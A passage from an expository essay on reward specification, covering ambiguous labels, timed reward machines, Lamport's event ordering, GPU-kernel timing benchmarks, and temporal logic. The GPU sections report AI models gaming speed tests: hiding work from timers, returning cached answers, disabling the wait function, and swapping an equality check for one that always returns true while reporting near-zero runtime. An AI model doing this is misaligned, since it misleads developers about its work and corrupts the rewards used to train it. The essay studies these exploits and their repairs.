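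Detectors did well when success depended on which object had moved, but scored close to chance when it depended on whether two things had touched. On assembly tasks with a lot of contact, none scored above 0.60. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to report success, and longer reasoning didn't help. Cropping the picture to the part that decided the outcome raised the best model's score by about two points. For the hospital robot, "the tray is on the desk" should be easier to judge than "the robot's arm touched the patient", but the second carries the larger penalty.

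Specialized training helps on familiar equipment. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained a judge on 52,598 episode records and reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on 268 new episodes from one model of robot. But all five specialist detectors in FailBench scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. A hospital shouldn't expect accuracy measured on one robot to hold for another.

Judges do better with software agents that operate computers through the screen or by commands. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), human annotators confirmed 475 of the 480 runs that the judge had accepted, and rated the other five as partial successes. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) compared a judge with people on 80 tasks. The judge never passed a task that people failed, but it failed five of the 20 that people passed. If its verdicts were used as rewards, no failure would be rewarded, but a quarter of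 the successes would go unrewarded.

Simulated robot benchmarks detect success with handwritten programs called success checkers, which read the positions of objects directly from the simulator. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the checkers for 142 tasks in three benchmarks. A language model compared each instruction with the checker's code and looked for situations in which the two would conflict. The researchers' system then recreated those situations in the simulator, and a second model, which never saw the code, judged the images.

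Song and colleagues found 61 defects in 49 tasks. Forty of the defects made a checker accept an attempt that didn't fulfil the instruction, and 21 made it reject one that did. One checker reported that a robot had placed a computer mouse on a stand when the gripper still held it 21 cm above. It checked whether the robot had sent the command to open its gripper, but not whether the gripper had let go. Another checker accepted a stack of blocks that was already toppling. Repairing the checkers changed up to 9.1% of the verdicts on a robot policy's attempts.

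In experiments like Li and colleagues', the simulator produces the "true" labels using code that a person has to write. The repairs involved choices too. Song and colleagues count a success only once its conditions have held for one second, which rules out the toppling stack but accepts one that falls after two seconds. They also removed every condition that the instruction doesn't mention, such as a requirement that two bottles end up at the centre of the table. That is a sensible reading of "pick up the bottles", but the original programmer may have intended another.

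### A noisy label or a missing fact

*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work on noisy reward machines, states the assumption behind all these methods, which is that a true labelling function exists even though the agent can't see it. One of its examples is a self-driving car with slush on its camera. There is still a fact about whether the traffic light was red, and a clean lens would show it.

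In the earlier example, the robot sets the tray down at 16:58 and a nurse picks it up at 17:03. "Delivered" can mean set down or received. These two readings give two labelling functions, L₁ and L₂, and neither is the true one. Neither paper on noisy reward machines covers this case, so the following argument extends their results.

The equivalence theorem still holds for each reading separately. It gives two POMDPs with the same hospital and observations but different rules for when the machine changes state and gives reward. The result about detectors also still holds. Changing M does not change the optimal behaviour under either reading, so the hospital can't use a better detector to decide which reading to adopt.

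With a single L, a robot that can observe everything on the ward gains nothing from seeing the labels, but this result no longer holds when there are two candidates for L. If the machine labels the delivery at 17:03 instead of 16:58, the robot learns that this hospital counts receipts, and it can set off earlier the next day. It couldn't have learned this by watching the ward more closely, because the label carries information about what the hospital decided to count.

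The methods for tracking progress no longer have a single correct state to estimate, because at 17:00 the machine state is "empty" under L₁ and "loaded" under L₂. If half the annotators use each meaning, a TDM network trained on their labels will give each state a probability of about 0.5. These probabilities reflect the split among annotators, though they look like ordinary uncertainty.

The difference shows up in the average return over many shifts. Suppose first that it is unknown whether the second tray arrived before 17:00, and that it did on half of such shifts. The correct return is 14.0 on some shifts and 8.1 on others, so an agent that plans for the average of about 11 is planning correctly. Now suppose that the tray always reaches the desk at 16:58 and the nurse always takes it at 17:03. If the hospital settles on one meaning, the return is either 14.0 on every such shift or 8.1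 on every such shift. It averages 11 only if the hospital keeps changing its rule.

If the hospital has chosen a reading, or will choose one, and the robot doesn't know which, the robot can assign a probability to each reading and solve one larger POMDP with the reading as part of the hidden state. If nobody will ever choose, the probabilities aren't about anything, and the robot needs a different kind of decision rule.

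If all admissible labelling functions give the same labels for a history, they also give the same machine state and reward. Any remaining uncertainty is ordinary noise, so everything above still applies. A robot can sometimes bring about this agreement. Handing the tray directly to a nurse at 16:58 counts as delivery on both readings, much as the simulated car removed doubt by driving close to the pillar.

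When labels conflict, a designer has to work out which problem is the cause. One test is to give the judges better evidence. *EVIDENT* (2026) checks whether agents that operate software through the screen base their answers on what they saw. With raw screenshots, a model judge agreed with people 58% to 72% of the time. When the developers first extracted the relevant evidence, agreement rose to between 89% and 97%, so most of the disagreement came from noise. Some of the remaining disagreement was about what counts as evidence. In one case, a person and one model accepted an answer based on search results, while two other models with the same record insisted on the city's own alerts page.

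*GoldiBench* (2026) tests whether agents using professional editing tools apply an effect in the right amount. GPT-6.1 and Opus 5.5 misjudged 14% of the cases with a known answer. When the amount was 75% or 125% of the target, every judge, including a numerical measure of the difference, agreed with people only 48% to 58% of the time. People also rejected a fifth of the results that matched the target exactly, so some of this disagreement must come from unreliable human judgement rather than from indeterminacy in "the right amount".

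Agreement rates alone can't show whether annotators disagreed because one of them missed evidence or because they interpreted the instruction differently. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time on whether a phone agent had succeeded, and they settled the rest by discussion. A discussion might reveal an overlooked screenshot, or it might end in a choice between two meanings of the instruction, but either way it produces a single final label. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) checks whether its labelling task is well-posed before it scores any judge, which is good practice, but it then takes a majority vote among three annotators, which gives an answer whether or not there is a fact to find. Recording the reason for each disagreement along with the final label would help.

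Benchmarks can also make the problem look smaller than it is. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of their examples and replaced any with a wrong or ambiguous label. Song and colleagues counted a defect only if the pictures made it clear. Both choices are reasonable for measuring errors, but we can learn little from the resulting figures about cases like the tray.

### When the model of the world changes

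An objective can start with a clear meaning and lose it later. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that replaces its *ontology*, the model it uses to describe its environment. Suppose its goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, the goal no longer determines how good each state is.

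The paper proposes translating the new model back into the old one. A map φ takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one, and the agent values the new state at the average value of those old states, weighted by their probabilities. A program finds φ by searching for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions about actions and sensor readings as accurately as possible.

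In the worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers there are five. The best map the program found sends each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and the new second and fourth positions to the old second and third. It splits the middle position almost evenly, 0.503 to the old second and 0.496 to the old third. The agent's goal survives because the new right end maps to the old right end.

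A different goal would not have translated as well. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old third position, the new fourth position would be worth 1 and the middle one 0.496. The agent knows the corridor's whole layout, and the old description doesn't fit it, so 0.496 is not the probability that the middle position is really the third.

For an event-based objective, the map φ makes a missing fact look exactly like a noisy label. L takes states of the old model, so the agent must apply φ before it can label anything. If the old objective rewarded reaching the third position, the middle position now produces the label "third" with probability 0.496. An agent that treats this as sensor noise and updates by IBU can stand in the middle for five steps and become 97% confident that it has reached the third position.

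The method is a first attempt that de Blanc calls ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states and becomes impractical for large ones. The agent may also have better information than the search uses, since the evidence that the corridor has five positions may show how they relate to the old four. The hospital can face the same problem without a new physics. If it replaces its ward desk with a row of lockers, each with its own sensor, somebody has to decide whether a medicine in a locker is on the ward.

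An objective defined entirely by sensor readings would avoid the translation, because the readings stay the same when the model changes. The paper rejects this option because designers care about what happens in the environment, and an agent may try to manipulate a signal that stands in for it. A hospital robot rewarded for each signal from the pressure pad would never need to reinterpret its goal, but it could earn the reward by leaning on the desk.

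## Deadlines and measured finishing times

Even a pressure pad that detects every tray must also record when each one arrives. A small error in that time hardly matters when the robot is an hour early, but it can decide the whole reward when the tray lands within a second or two of the 17:00 deadline. Timing errors matter even more when speed is the objective, as when developers reward a language model for writing faster programs, because every reward then depends on a start time and a finish time.

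### Reward machines with clocks

The hospital robot's reward machine relies on the label *late* to register the deadline, so the labelling function has to track the time. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) moves the timing into the machine. Its *timed reward machine* has *clocks* that measure elapsed time. A transition can have a *guard*, a condition on the clocks such as x ≤ 30 that must hold before the machine can take the transition, and a *reset*, which sets chosen clocks back to zero. The machine can give rewards for transitions and penalties for time spent in a state.

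Suppose the hospital wants each medicine to arrive within 30 minutes of a nurse's request. The label *request* resets the clock x, and the robot then earns 10 at the label *ward* if x ≤ 30 and nothing otherwise. With only one clock, a second request would reset x while the first medicine was still on its way, giving the robot another 30 minutes to deliver it. The hospital therefore needs a separate clock for each open request. It also has to decide when a request begins, as well as when a delivery ends.

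Roy and colleagues let the agent choose how long to wait before each move, and every move takes one unit of time. In one small example, the agent goes from place s₀ to s₁, s₂ and then s₃. It earns 5 for entering s₁ and 10 for entering s₃. Waiting costs 2 per unit of time in s₀, 1 in s₁ and 4 in s₂. Two runs make the same moves with different waits.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in s₀ | 2 | 2 |
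| Enters s₁ and earns 5 | at time 3 | at time 3 |
| Wait in s₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Enters s₂ | at time 5 | at time 4 |
| Wait in s₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Enters s₃ and earns 10 | at time 6 | at time 6 |

If time passes in whole steps and γ = 0.9, the returns are

first run: 5 − 2(1 + 0.9) − 0.9³ × 1 + 0.9⁵ × 10 ≈ 6.4

second run: 5 − 2(1 + 0.9) + 0.9⁴ × (10 − 4) ≈ 5.1

In continuous time, the penalty for waiting builds up smoothly, so the formula replaces each sum over steps with an integral. The penalty for the two-unit wait in s₀ is then 3.6 instead of 3.8, and the returns are about 6.6 and 5.4. The first run is better in both discrete and continuous time because the agent does its last waiting where the penalty is low.

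Both runs reach s₃ at time 6, but the formula discounts the reward of 10 by 0.9⁵ in the first run and by 0.9⁴ in the second. Roy and colleagues follow a standard convention that dates a reward to when the agent decides on its next wait and move. In the second run, the agent makes its last decision at time 4. If the formula dated the two rewards to when the agent enters s₁ and s₃, without changing the waiting costs, the whole-step returns would be 4.4 and 2.5.

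Under this convention, a long delay can leave the reward unchanged. Suppose waiting carries no penalty and a robot decides at time 0 to wait 20 units and then hand over a medicine. It receives the full reward of 10, although the handover ends at time 21. A robot that makes 21 moves without waiting completes the handover at the same time but receives only 10 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 1.2. A designer can discourage the first robot's behavior by penalizing waiting, but must then set the penalty to compensate for the choice of timestamp.

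How finely the clock divides time can matter even more. In another of Roy and colleagues' examples, an agent receives 5 for its first move and 7 for its second. If it doesn't wait at all before the first move, it receives −10 instead of the 5, and if it waits a whole unit, it receives −10 instead of the 7. Each unit of waiting subtracts 1. With a whole-step clock, waiting 0 returns −3.7, waiting 1 returns −4.1, and no policy has a positive return. With a continuous clock, waiting 0.1 returns about 11.1. Shorter waits return more, approaching 11.3, but with no wait at all the agent receives −10 for its first move. There is therefore no best policy, because a slightly shorter wait is always better. A real clock has a shortest tick, so the best wait on a real machine depends on the length of that tick.

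Rewarding an agent for meeting intermediate deadlines can make a timed task easier to learn. Roy and colleagues trained a simulated taxi to pick up a passenger after at least 12 time units, visit a green zone within the next 15 and reach the destination within 15 more. The taxi did not learn the task reliably when it was rewarded only for completing all of it, but it succeeded when it was also rewarded along the way. However, each extra reward adds another event whose timing someone has to determine.

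### Which moment gets the timestamp

Suppose the robot must deliver a medicine before 17:00:00. The pad signals a delivery once it has detected a steady weight for two seconds, and the ward terminal takes another three seconds to log the delivery.

| Moment | Time | Reward if this moment counts |
|---|---|---|
| The tray touches the pad | 16:59:57 | 10 |
| The pad signals a delivery | 16:59:59 | 10 |
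| The terminal writes to the log | 17:00:02 | 0 |

The guard x < 17:00:00 is exact, but it doesn't specify which of these times to use for x. Roy and colleagues require that the guards on competing transitions never overlap, so every clock reading leads to a single result, even in borderline cases. A difference of one clock tick can therefore change the score by the full 10 points.

Rounding raises the same problem. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) explains that an event happened at 3:15 if it occurred after the clock read 3:15 and before it read 3:16. On a clock that shows only minutes, a tray that lands at 17:00:40 therefore arrives "at 17:00". If x is the recorded time, the tray meets a deadline written as x ≤ 17:00 but misses one written as x < 17:00.

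Dating a delivery to its *occurrence* best matches what the hospital cares about, but nobody observes that moment directly. The hospital would have to subtract the pad's two-second delay, and it couldn't settle the afternoon's rewards at 17:00 because reports of earlier deliveries might not have arrived yet. Dating a delivery to its *detection* is simpler, but a robot that presses down on the tray to steady it sooner could get a recorded time one second earlier without delivering any earlier.

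If the *report* sets the date, a slow network can cost the robot its reward through no fault of its own. For harms, this rule is dangerous, because a robot could shrink a discounted penalty, or escape it altogether, just by delaying the report. A hospital could reasonably date deliveries to their detection and injuries to their occurrence. (Insurers and laws on reporting incidents have to choose between similar dates.)

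The hospital can also make each tick of the clock matter less by reducing the reward gradually around 17:00. This works well for a medicine that gradually becomes less useful, but badly for one that's needed to start an operation at 17:00.

### Two clocks without a shared order

Suppose the robot earns its 10 points only if the medicine arrives before a doctor cancels the prescription. The ward terminal records the delivery at 16:58:10, and the pharmacy's computer records the cancellation at 16:58:30. Nobody has compared the two clocks, which could be a minute apart, so the timestamps don't show which event came first.

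Lamport studied this problem in *distributed systems*, where separate processes each have their own sequence of events and communicate by sending messages. He defined an order without using clocks. Event a *happened before* event b in any of three cases:

- a and b belong to the same process, and a comes first in it.
- a is the sending of a message, and b is the receipt of that message.
- a happened before some event c, and c happened before b.

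Two events are *concurrent* if neither happened before the other in Lamport's relation. They may occur at different times, but no chain of messages leads from one to the other, so neither could have affected the other. If no message passed between the ward and the pharmacy, the delivery and the cancellation are concurrent, and Lamport's relation does not order them.

There is presumably still a fact about which event came first in physical time, so in that sense of "before" the answer is merely unknown. In a later commentary on the paper, Lamport explains that his idea came from special relativity, in which observers can disagree about which of two events happened first. This is irrelevant to a hospital, because observers can disagree about the order of events 100 metres apart only if the events happen within about a third of a microsecond of each other. But Lamport also argues that a specification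 must refer to events that the system can observe, and a system can observe physical time only with real clocks, which are never perfect.

A system can complete the order by numbering its events. In Lamport's method, each process has a counter that it increases between events, and every message includes the sender's current number. When a process receives a message, it moves its counter past that number. If event a happened before event b, a has the lower number. The system sorts all events by number and breaks ties with an arbitrary ranking of the processes. Lamport stresses that this order isn't unique, because different counters that follow the rules can order concurrent events differently. If the robot's 10 points depend on the order of two concurrent events, whoever sets up the counters or the ranking decides whether the robot gets them.

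The numbering can also contradict what people know. Suppose the doctor enters the cancellation and then telephones a nurse, who accepts the medicine from the robot anyway. The delivery plainly came second, but the phone call was not a message within the system, so the delivery may have the lower number and earn the reward. Lamport describes the same anomaly with two people who issue requests on computers in different cities. One remedy is to have the nurse enter the cancellation's number with the delivery. The other is to use physical clocks that agree closely enough to satisfy

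ε / (1 − κ) ≤ μ

where ε is the largest difference between any two clocks, κ is the largest error in the rate at which a clock runs, and μ is the shortest time in which one event can influence another elsewhere. If a phone call takes at least five seconds, the hospital's clocks have to agree to within almost exactly five seconds. Lamport gives κ as about one part in a million for typical crystal clocks, so two clocks that start together would take about a month to drift that far apart.

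His rules don't allow a clock to be set back, so a robot that sets the ward terminal's clock back ten minutes breaks them. Message timestamps may reveal the change. If the pharmacy sends the ward a message at 17:01 and the ward records receiving it at 16:53, at least one of the clocks must be wrong.

Lamport also notes that the order of events can depend on what counts as an event. Receiving a message could mean setting a bit to signal its arrival or running the program that handles it. These definitions can give different orders, because a computer need not handle messages in the order they arrived. The same difficulties can arise within a single computer, because its parts work separately and signal to one another.

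### When a GPU program has finished

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, trained a language model to write faster programs for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning. They used the 250 tasks of KernelBench, a benchmark in which a model receives a working program and has to write a faster one that gives the same results. The reward was the speedup,

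r = (running time of the original program) / (running time of the new program)

An 18-fold speedup therefore earned 18 times as much as no improvement, before some later adjustments.

GPU programs are *asynchronous*. A program on the computer's main processor puts pieces of work, called kernels, into queues called *streams* and doesn't wait for the results. The instruction that starts a kernel can therefore return before the kernel has finished. The GPU runs the kernels in each stream in order, but it can work on several streams at once.

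KernelBench's timer put a start marker in the main stream, ran the program, and put an end marker in the same stream. The GPU recorded the time it reached each marker. The timer then waited for the GPU to finish everything, but the end marker already had its timestamp by then. If the program had put its work in a second stream, the GPU could reach the end marker while most of the work was still running. The output would still be correct in a test that waited for the work to finish.

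In an invented case, the original program takes 9 milliseconds, and the new one does the same 9 milliseconds of work in a second stream.

| Moment that could count as "finished" | Time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction to start the work returns | 0.1 ms | 90 |
| The main stream reaches the end marker | 0.5 ms | 18 |
| The second stream finishes its work | 9.0 ms | 1 |
| The main processor has read the result | 9.2 ms | 0.98 |

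Li, Sun and colleagues found that 82 of the 250 programs from their first round of training exploited this gap. The average speedup appeared to be 18-fold, although moving the work to other streams hadn't made it any faster. Using several streams can also legitimately speed up a program when its parts can run at the same time, so a second stream doesn't by itself prove that anything is wrong.

"Finished" is less open to interpretation here than "delivered" was for the tray at 16:58, although each moment in the table is the end of something and programmers have uses for all of them. People who want a faster program want its result sooner, which rules out the first two moments. The original timer measured the wrong event. The choice between the last two moments usually makes little difference.

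Li, Sun and colleagues took unusual care to limit random error. They gave each test its own GPU, ran the original and new programs in random order, and repeated the comparison for 30 minutes. They divided the measurements into seven groups, discarded results that varied too much between groups, and took the median of the group averages. If a speedup was above 3 or more than twice the previous best, they repeated the test on another GPU and accepted the result only if the two agreed to within 10%. These are good precautions against noise, but they can't detect a timer that consistently stops too early, because the false speedup would be much the same in every group and on every GPU.

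### What the repair changed

The repaired timer makes the main stream wait for the program's other streams before the GPU reaches the end marker. "Finished" now means every known stream has completed its work. In the invented example, this change lowers the speedup from 18 to 1. The final model's average speedup was 3.12, with a median of 1.42.

Lamport's ordering explains why the repair works, though Li, Sun and colleagues don't mention it. Under the original timer, the end of the work in the second stream and the end marker in the main stream were concurrent, so the marker's timestamp was no evidence that the work was done. The repair adds a signal from one stream to the other, so the work has to happen before the marker.

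The new rule works only if the list of the program's streams is complete and all the relevant work takes place between the markers. Li, Sun and colleagues found programs that stored the result of an earlier run and returned it when a new input occupied the same address in memory, so most of the work took place before the start marker. The stored answer should have been wrong for the new input, but in a few cases it was close enough to pass the correctness test. Other programs finished quickly by doing a smaller task than the one set, for example by processing a smaller batch of data.

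Even for a program that isn't designed to game the timer, it can be hard to decide what should count as running time. Many programs do slow preparation once and then run quickly many times. Excluding the preparation makes sense for a company that will run the program a million times, but it misleads somebody who will run it once. Storing results for reuse can also be a sensible optimization if inputs recur. Li, Sun and colleagues ruled this out for their task by instructing the model not to reuse earlier results.

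They added more general defences too. When a reward jumped, a second language model checked the program for cheating and caught a little over 60% of cases. They capped rewards at 1.5 standard deviations above the average, which stops one enormous false speedup from dominating training, but the false speedup still receives the highest reward available.

### Tampering with the timer

The programs in CUDA-L1 moved work to where the timer didn't measure it, but didn't tamper with the timer. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a model that did. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast GPU program. The program searched the computer's memory for the answer that the scoring system had already calculated, and returned it. It also disabled the function that makes the scoring system wait for the GPU, so the system couldn't measure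 the real running time and the program appeared almost infinitely fast. Making the timer wait for more streams would not have helped, because the program had disabled the wait function.

In another of METR's examples, o3 replaced the test of whether two results were equal with one that always returned "true". It could then skip the slow calculation, and in its explanation it put the running time at about 0 milliseconds.

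METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and occurred in every run of one of those tasks. METR suggests that the difference may arise because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. These rates include many exploits that had nothing to do with time. In the GPU case, o3 seems unlikely to have been unaware of what the designer wanted, since it answered "no" all ten times METR asked whether its plan followed the user's intention.

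People who took METR's tests earned more for better scores, yet METR knew of only one case in which a person cheated much as the models did. METR notes in a footnote that people had easier ways to cheat, and that they occasionally did so, for example by starting their clocks late. Someone who reads the task for ten minutes before starting the clock has done some of the work before timing begins, like a program that returns a stored result. METR may therefore know of only one case partly because people could easily cheat without touching the code.

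### Timing exploits in 2026

Timing exploits have continued despite the repairs. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA built *SOL-ExecBench*, a GPU benchmark, and ran AI agents on its 235 problems. They flagged 14.5% of the agents' submissions for reward hacking of any kind. This rate isn't directly comparable to the third of CUDA-L1 programs that exploited a single loophole, because the agents, tests and kinds of cheating all differ.

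Some agents hid work from the timer in extra streams or in background tasks on the CPU. Others returned an object that looked like a finished result but did the calculation only when the correctness test compared it with the right answer. One program used a recording of GPU work that could be replayed for timing. Its first run did the calculation and filled the output with correct results, but the recording had missed the calculation, so the timed replays did almost nothing.

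Lin and colleagues' evaluator now bans extra streams, counts background tasks, rejects results that aren't fully calculated, and checks that nobody has replaced the timing functions. It also moves the inputs to new memory addresses between runs, so a program can't recognize an old input by its address. A language model inspects the code, and a person reviews any program that might become a new baseline. The ban also prevents legitimate programs from using extra streams, but Lin and colleagues think this is acceptable because large calculations usually gain little from them.

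A physical limit on speed can reveal a false finishing time even when the exploit is unknown. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's makers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, calculates this limit for multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds at the chip's top speed, and moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. The two can overlap, so the limit is the larger number. Any program that seems to run faster must be exploiting an error. But the check would miss a program that takes 0.3 milliseconds and hides a third of its work from the timer, because its measured time of 0.2 milliseconds is still above the limit.

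A very large speedup can also be genuine. One task in CUDA-L1 multiplied a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off its main diagonal, by another matrix. The model scaled each row of the other matrix instead of doing the full multiplication, and the program ran 64 times faster. A limit calculated for the full multiplication could wrongly flag such a program. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their limits can miss such shortcuts, because they calculate the limits from the sizes of the matrices and not from the numbers inside.

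Developers have also changed the reward so that a false measurement earns less. *DR. KERNEL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 point for a correct program plus its speedup, which is capped at 3 partly to limit the effect of timing errors. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward curve that flattens as speedup rises and never exceeds 1. *CUDA Agent* (2026) replaces the speedup with a test of whether the program cuts a baseline's running time by more than 5%.

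| Measured speedup | CUDA-L1, before adjustments | Liu and colleagues | Tehrani and colleagues | Passes the test in *CUDA Agent* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 1.04 | 2.04 | 0.56 | No |
| 1.06 | 1.06 | 2.06 | 0.56 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 18 | 18 | 4 | 1.00 | Yes |

Under any of the three newer rewards, a false 18-fold speedup scores little or no higher than a false 3-fold speedup. But a false 3-fold speedup still scores well, and a real 64-fold improvement scores hardly any higher. The test in *CUDA Agent* also works like a deadline. If the baseline takes 10 milliseconds, a program passes at 9.49 milliseconds and fails at 9.51, so a tiny timing error can decide the result.

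Liu and colleagues also record which kernels run and reject a program if none of the model's own kernels do. This catches programs that contain a kernel but never use it. This check doesn't establish that a kernel that runs finishes before the timer stops.

Measured times can be wrong even when nothing is exploiting the timer. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) warns that measuring programs on the same machines that are running the training can "completely corrupt the timing signal". A brief disturbance can affect many of the programs in a few training steps while the overall statistics look normal. A timing service can also slow down without changing how many programs pass their tests. The paper recommends timing programs on a separate, controlled service and, when comparing models, running their programs at the same time so that a slowdown affects both sides.

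Another approach is to time the whole system that uses the program. For *RealisticTritonBench*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) took 31 tasks from real changes to widely used AI software. They put each new kernel back into that software and, where possible, measured the speed of the complete system. They argue that the test is harder to exploit when only a real improvement in the system's performance counts. If the next part of the system needs a kernel's result, that part will have to wait for any work hidden in another stream.

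On average, the models tested left the complete system's speed about the same. Timing the whole system also makes a good kernel harder to recognize. If a kernel accounts for 5% of the system's running time, doubling its speed makes the system only about 2.6% faster, and ordinary variation between runs could hide the gain. The designer still has to decide where the system ends, for example whether a chatbot has finished when it produces the last word of its answer or when that word reaches the user's screen.

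## Deciding that a task is complete

An agent can stop without finishing its task, so a timer's record of when it stopped doesn't show that the task is complete. An objective that rewards completion needs a rule for telling finished work from unfinished work, and somebody has to apply that rule, often with little evidence beyond the agent's own report.

### Crossing a street without having crossed it

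LibreTexts' *Interactions between situation type (Aktionsart) and grammatical aspect* uses two examples to separate Vendler's activities from his accomplishments. Speaking Etruscan is an activity, so if George was speaking Etruscan, then he spoke Etruscan, even if somebody interrupted him after one sentence. Running to the library is an accomplishment, which has an end, so if Sarah was running to the library, it doesn't follow that she ran to the library, because she may have turned back before she got there.

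A person can have been crossing a street without ever having crossed it, a puzzle the linguist David Dowty called the *imperfective paradox*. Zucchi points out in *Progressive* that it isn't a paradox in the logician's sense, but that it refutes some theories of what "-ing" means. Dana Scott and Richard Montague had proposed that "Mary is crossing the street" is true at a moment if and only if "Mary crosses the street" is true throughout some interval around that moment. This works for walking, but it implies that everyone who is crossing a street gets across.

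Dowty's own solution, roughly, is that Mary is crossing the street if she would reach the other side in the normal course of things. Terence Parsons held instead that a crossing can be under way without ever culminating, and that "crossed" is true only if it culminates. Neither was writing about rewards, but their theories can imply different ones. Suppose the hospital gives its robot 3 points if it is delivering a medicine when the shift ends at 17:00. At that time the robot is carrying the medicine along the corridor to the ward, but its battery is too low to get there. On Dowty's account it probably isn't delivering the medicine, because in the normal course of things it would stop before reaching the ward, but on Parsons's account it can be. An event detector for Dowty's reading would have to predict the rest of the journey.

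*Modeling progress* (Nadathur and Bar-Asher Siegal, 2022) describes an accomplishment as a sequence of stages leading to a specific culmination. The stages are natural places to give partial credit, but a stage's value often depends on reaching the culmination. A robot that mops half a floor leaves half of it clean, but one that carries medicine only halfway to the ward hasn't helped the patient.

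Partial credit can also earn a robot more points for repeatedly starting tasks than for finishing them. Suppose a delivery is worth 10 points and has three stages of ten minutes each: collecting the medicine, crossing the building and handing it over. If the stages earn 4, 3 and 3 points, the robot can earn 20 points in an hour by making two deliveries, but it can earn 24 by collecting six medicines and delivering none. If the stages earn 2, 3 and 5 instead, collecting six medicines earns only 12 points, so the robot scores more by finishing its deliveries.

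Alternatively, the hospital could take back the credit whenever a delivery fails, as potential-based shaping does when an agent retreats. If a stage is useful by itself, the robot should keep credit equal to that stage's value.

### Tasks without a deadline

Suppose the hospital wants a medicine on the ward but doesn't say when. Designers can express this in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a formal language for describing infinite sequences of states. Its operator F means "eventually". If w is an infinite sequence and φ is a condition such as "the robot delivers the medicine", then

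w satisfies F φ if and only if φ holds at some step i of w

Anyone monitoring the robot sees only a finite part of the sequence. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) studies a version of LTL that gives verdicts on these partial records. The verdict is "true" if every infinite continuation of the record satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "?" otherwise.

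| Objective | Can a finite record confirm it? | Can a finite record refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the medicine eventually | Yes, once the robot delivers it | No |
| Never harm a patient | No | Yes, once the robot harms one |
| Deliver the medicine within 30 steps | Yes, once the robot delivers it in time | Yes, at step 30 |
| Eventually keep the ward stocked forever | No | No |

No finite record can refute the requirement that a robot "eventually" deliver, because the robot could still deliver at the next step. Even after a thousand idle shifts, the verdict is "?". A hospital that penalizes only proven failures will therefore never penalize the robot for failing to meet this requirement. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) calls properties that no finite record can refute *liveness* properties. By contrast, any violation of a *safety* property,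 such as never harming a patient, shows up after finitely many steps.

Amjad and colleagues treat "?" as the absence of a truth value, not a third one. For example, "either the light is eventually on or it is eventually off" is true before anyone looks at the light, although neither half has a verdict yet. Supervaluation has the same structure, with admissible readings in place of continuations. (This comparison isn't in their paper.) The practical difference is that waiting may replace a "?" with an answer, but it never settles which reading of "delivered" is meant.

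Objectives without a deadline are also hard to learn. In an example from Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, an agent has two actions and doesn't know which is which. Each time it tries the right one, it reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise stays where it is. The wrong one leads to a dead end with the same probability. Repeating the right action reaches the goal eventually with probability 1, so a perfect policy exists. But the probability that N tries reveal anything at all is at most

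1 − (1 − p)^N

With 1,000 tries, this is 63% if p is 0.001 but only 1% if p is 0.00001. However many tries the designer allows, a small enough p makes them almost useless, and the agent can then only guess.

Yang and colleagues prove that the problem is general. A learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy with high probability after finitely many tries in an unknown environment if and only if one can always tell within some fixed number of steps whether the agent has met the objective. The objective "never harm a patient" also fails this condition.

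A deadline helps by reducing the loss from a wrong guess. If p is 0.00001 and the agent has 100 steps, even the right action succeeds only 0.1% of the time, so the wrong one loses almost nothing. Discounting a reward of 1 for reaching the goal by γ = 0.99 has nearly the same effect. In both cases the agent still hasn't learned how to reach the goal, but the objective now gives little weight to goals that take so long.

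### Always leaving it to the next step

An agent can also know exactly how to complete a task and never do it. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, imagine an agent that wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. It can press the button now or do nothing, in which case it will face exactly the same choice at the next step, with the same program. The agent reasons as follows:

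1. Suppose I don't press the button now.
2. At the next step, I will either press it or have found an argument that it will get pressed eventually even if I don't press it then.
3. I trust my future reasoning, so if I find such an argument, its conclusion is true.
4. Either way the button gets pressed, so I don't need to press it now.

The same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*. No observation can refute the agent's belief that it will eventually press the button, because it could still do so after any number of steps.

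Step 3 contains the mistake. In the formal version, the agent acts on proofs in some logical theory T, and it trusts its successor's proofs in the same theory. T therefore has to include, for every statement φ, the principle

if T proves φ, then φ is true

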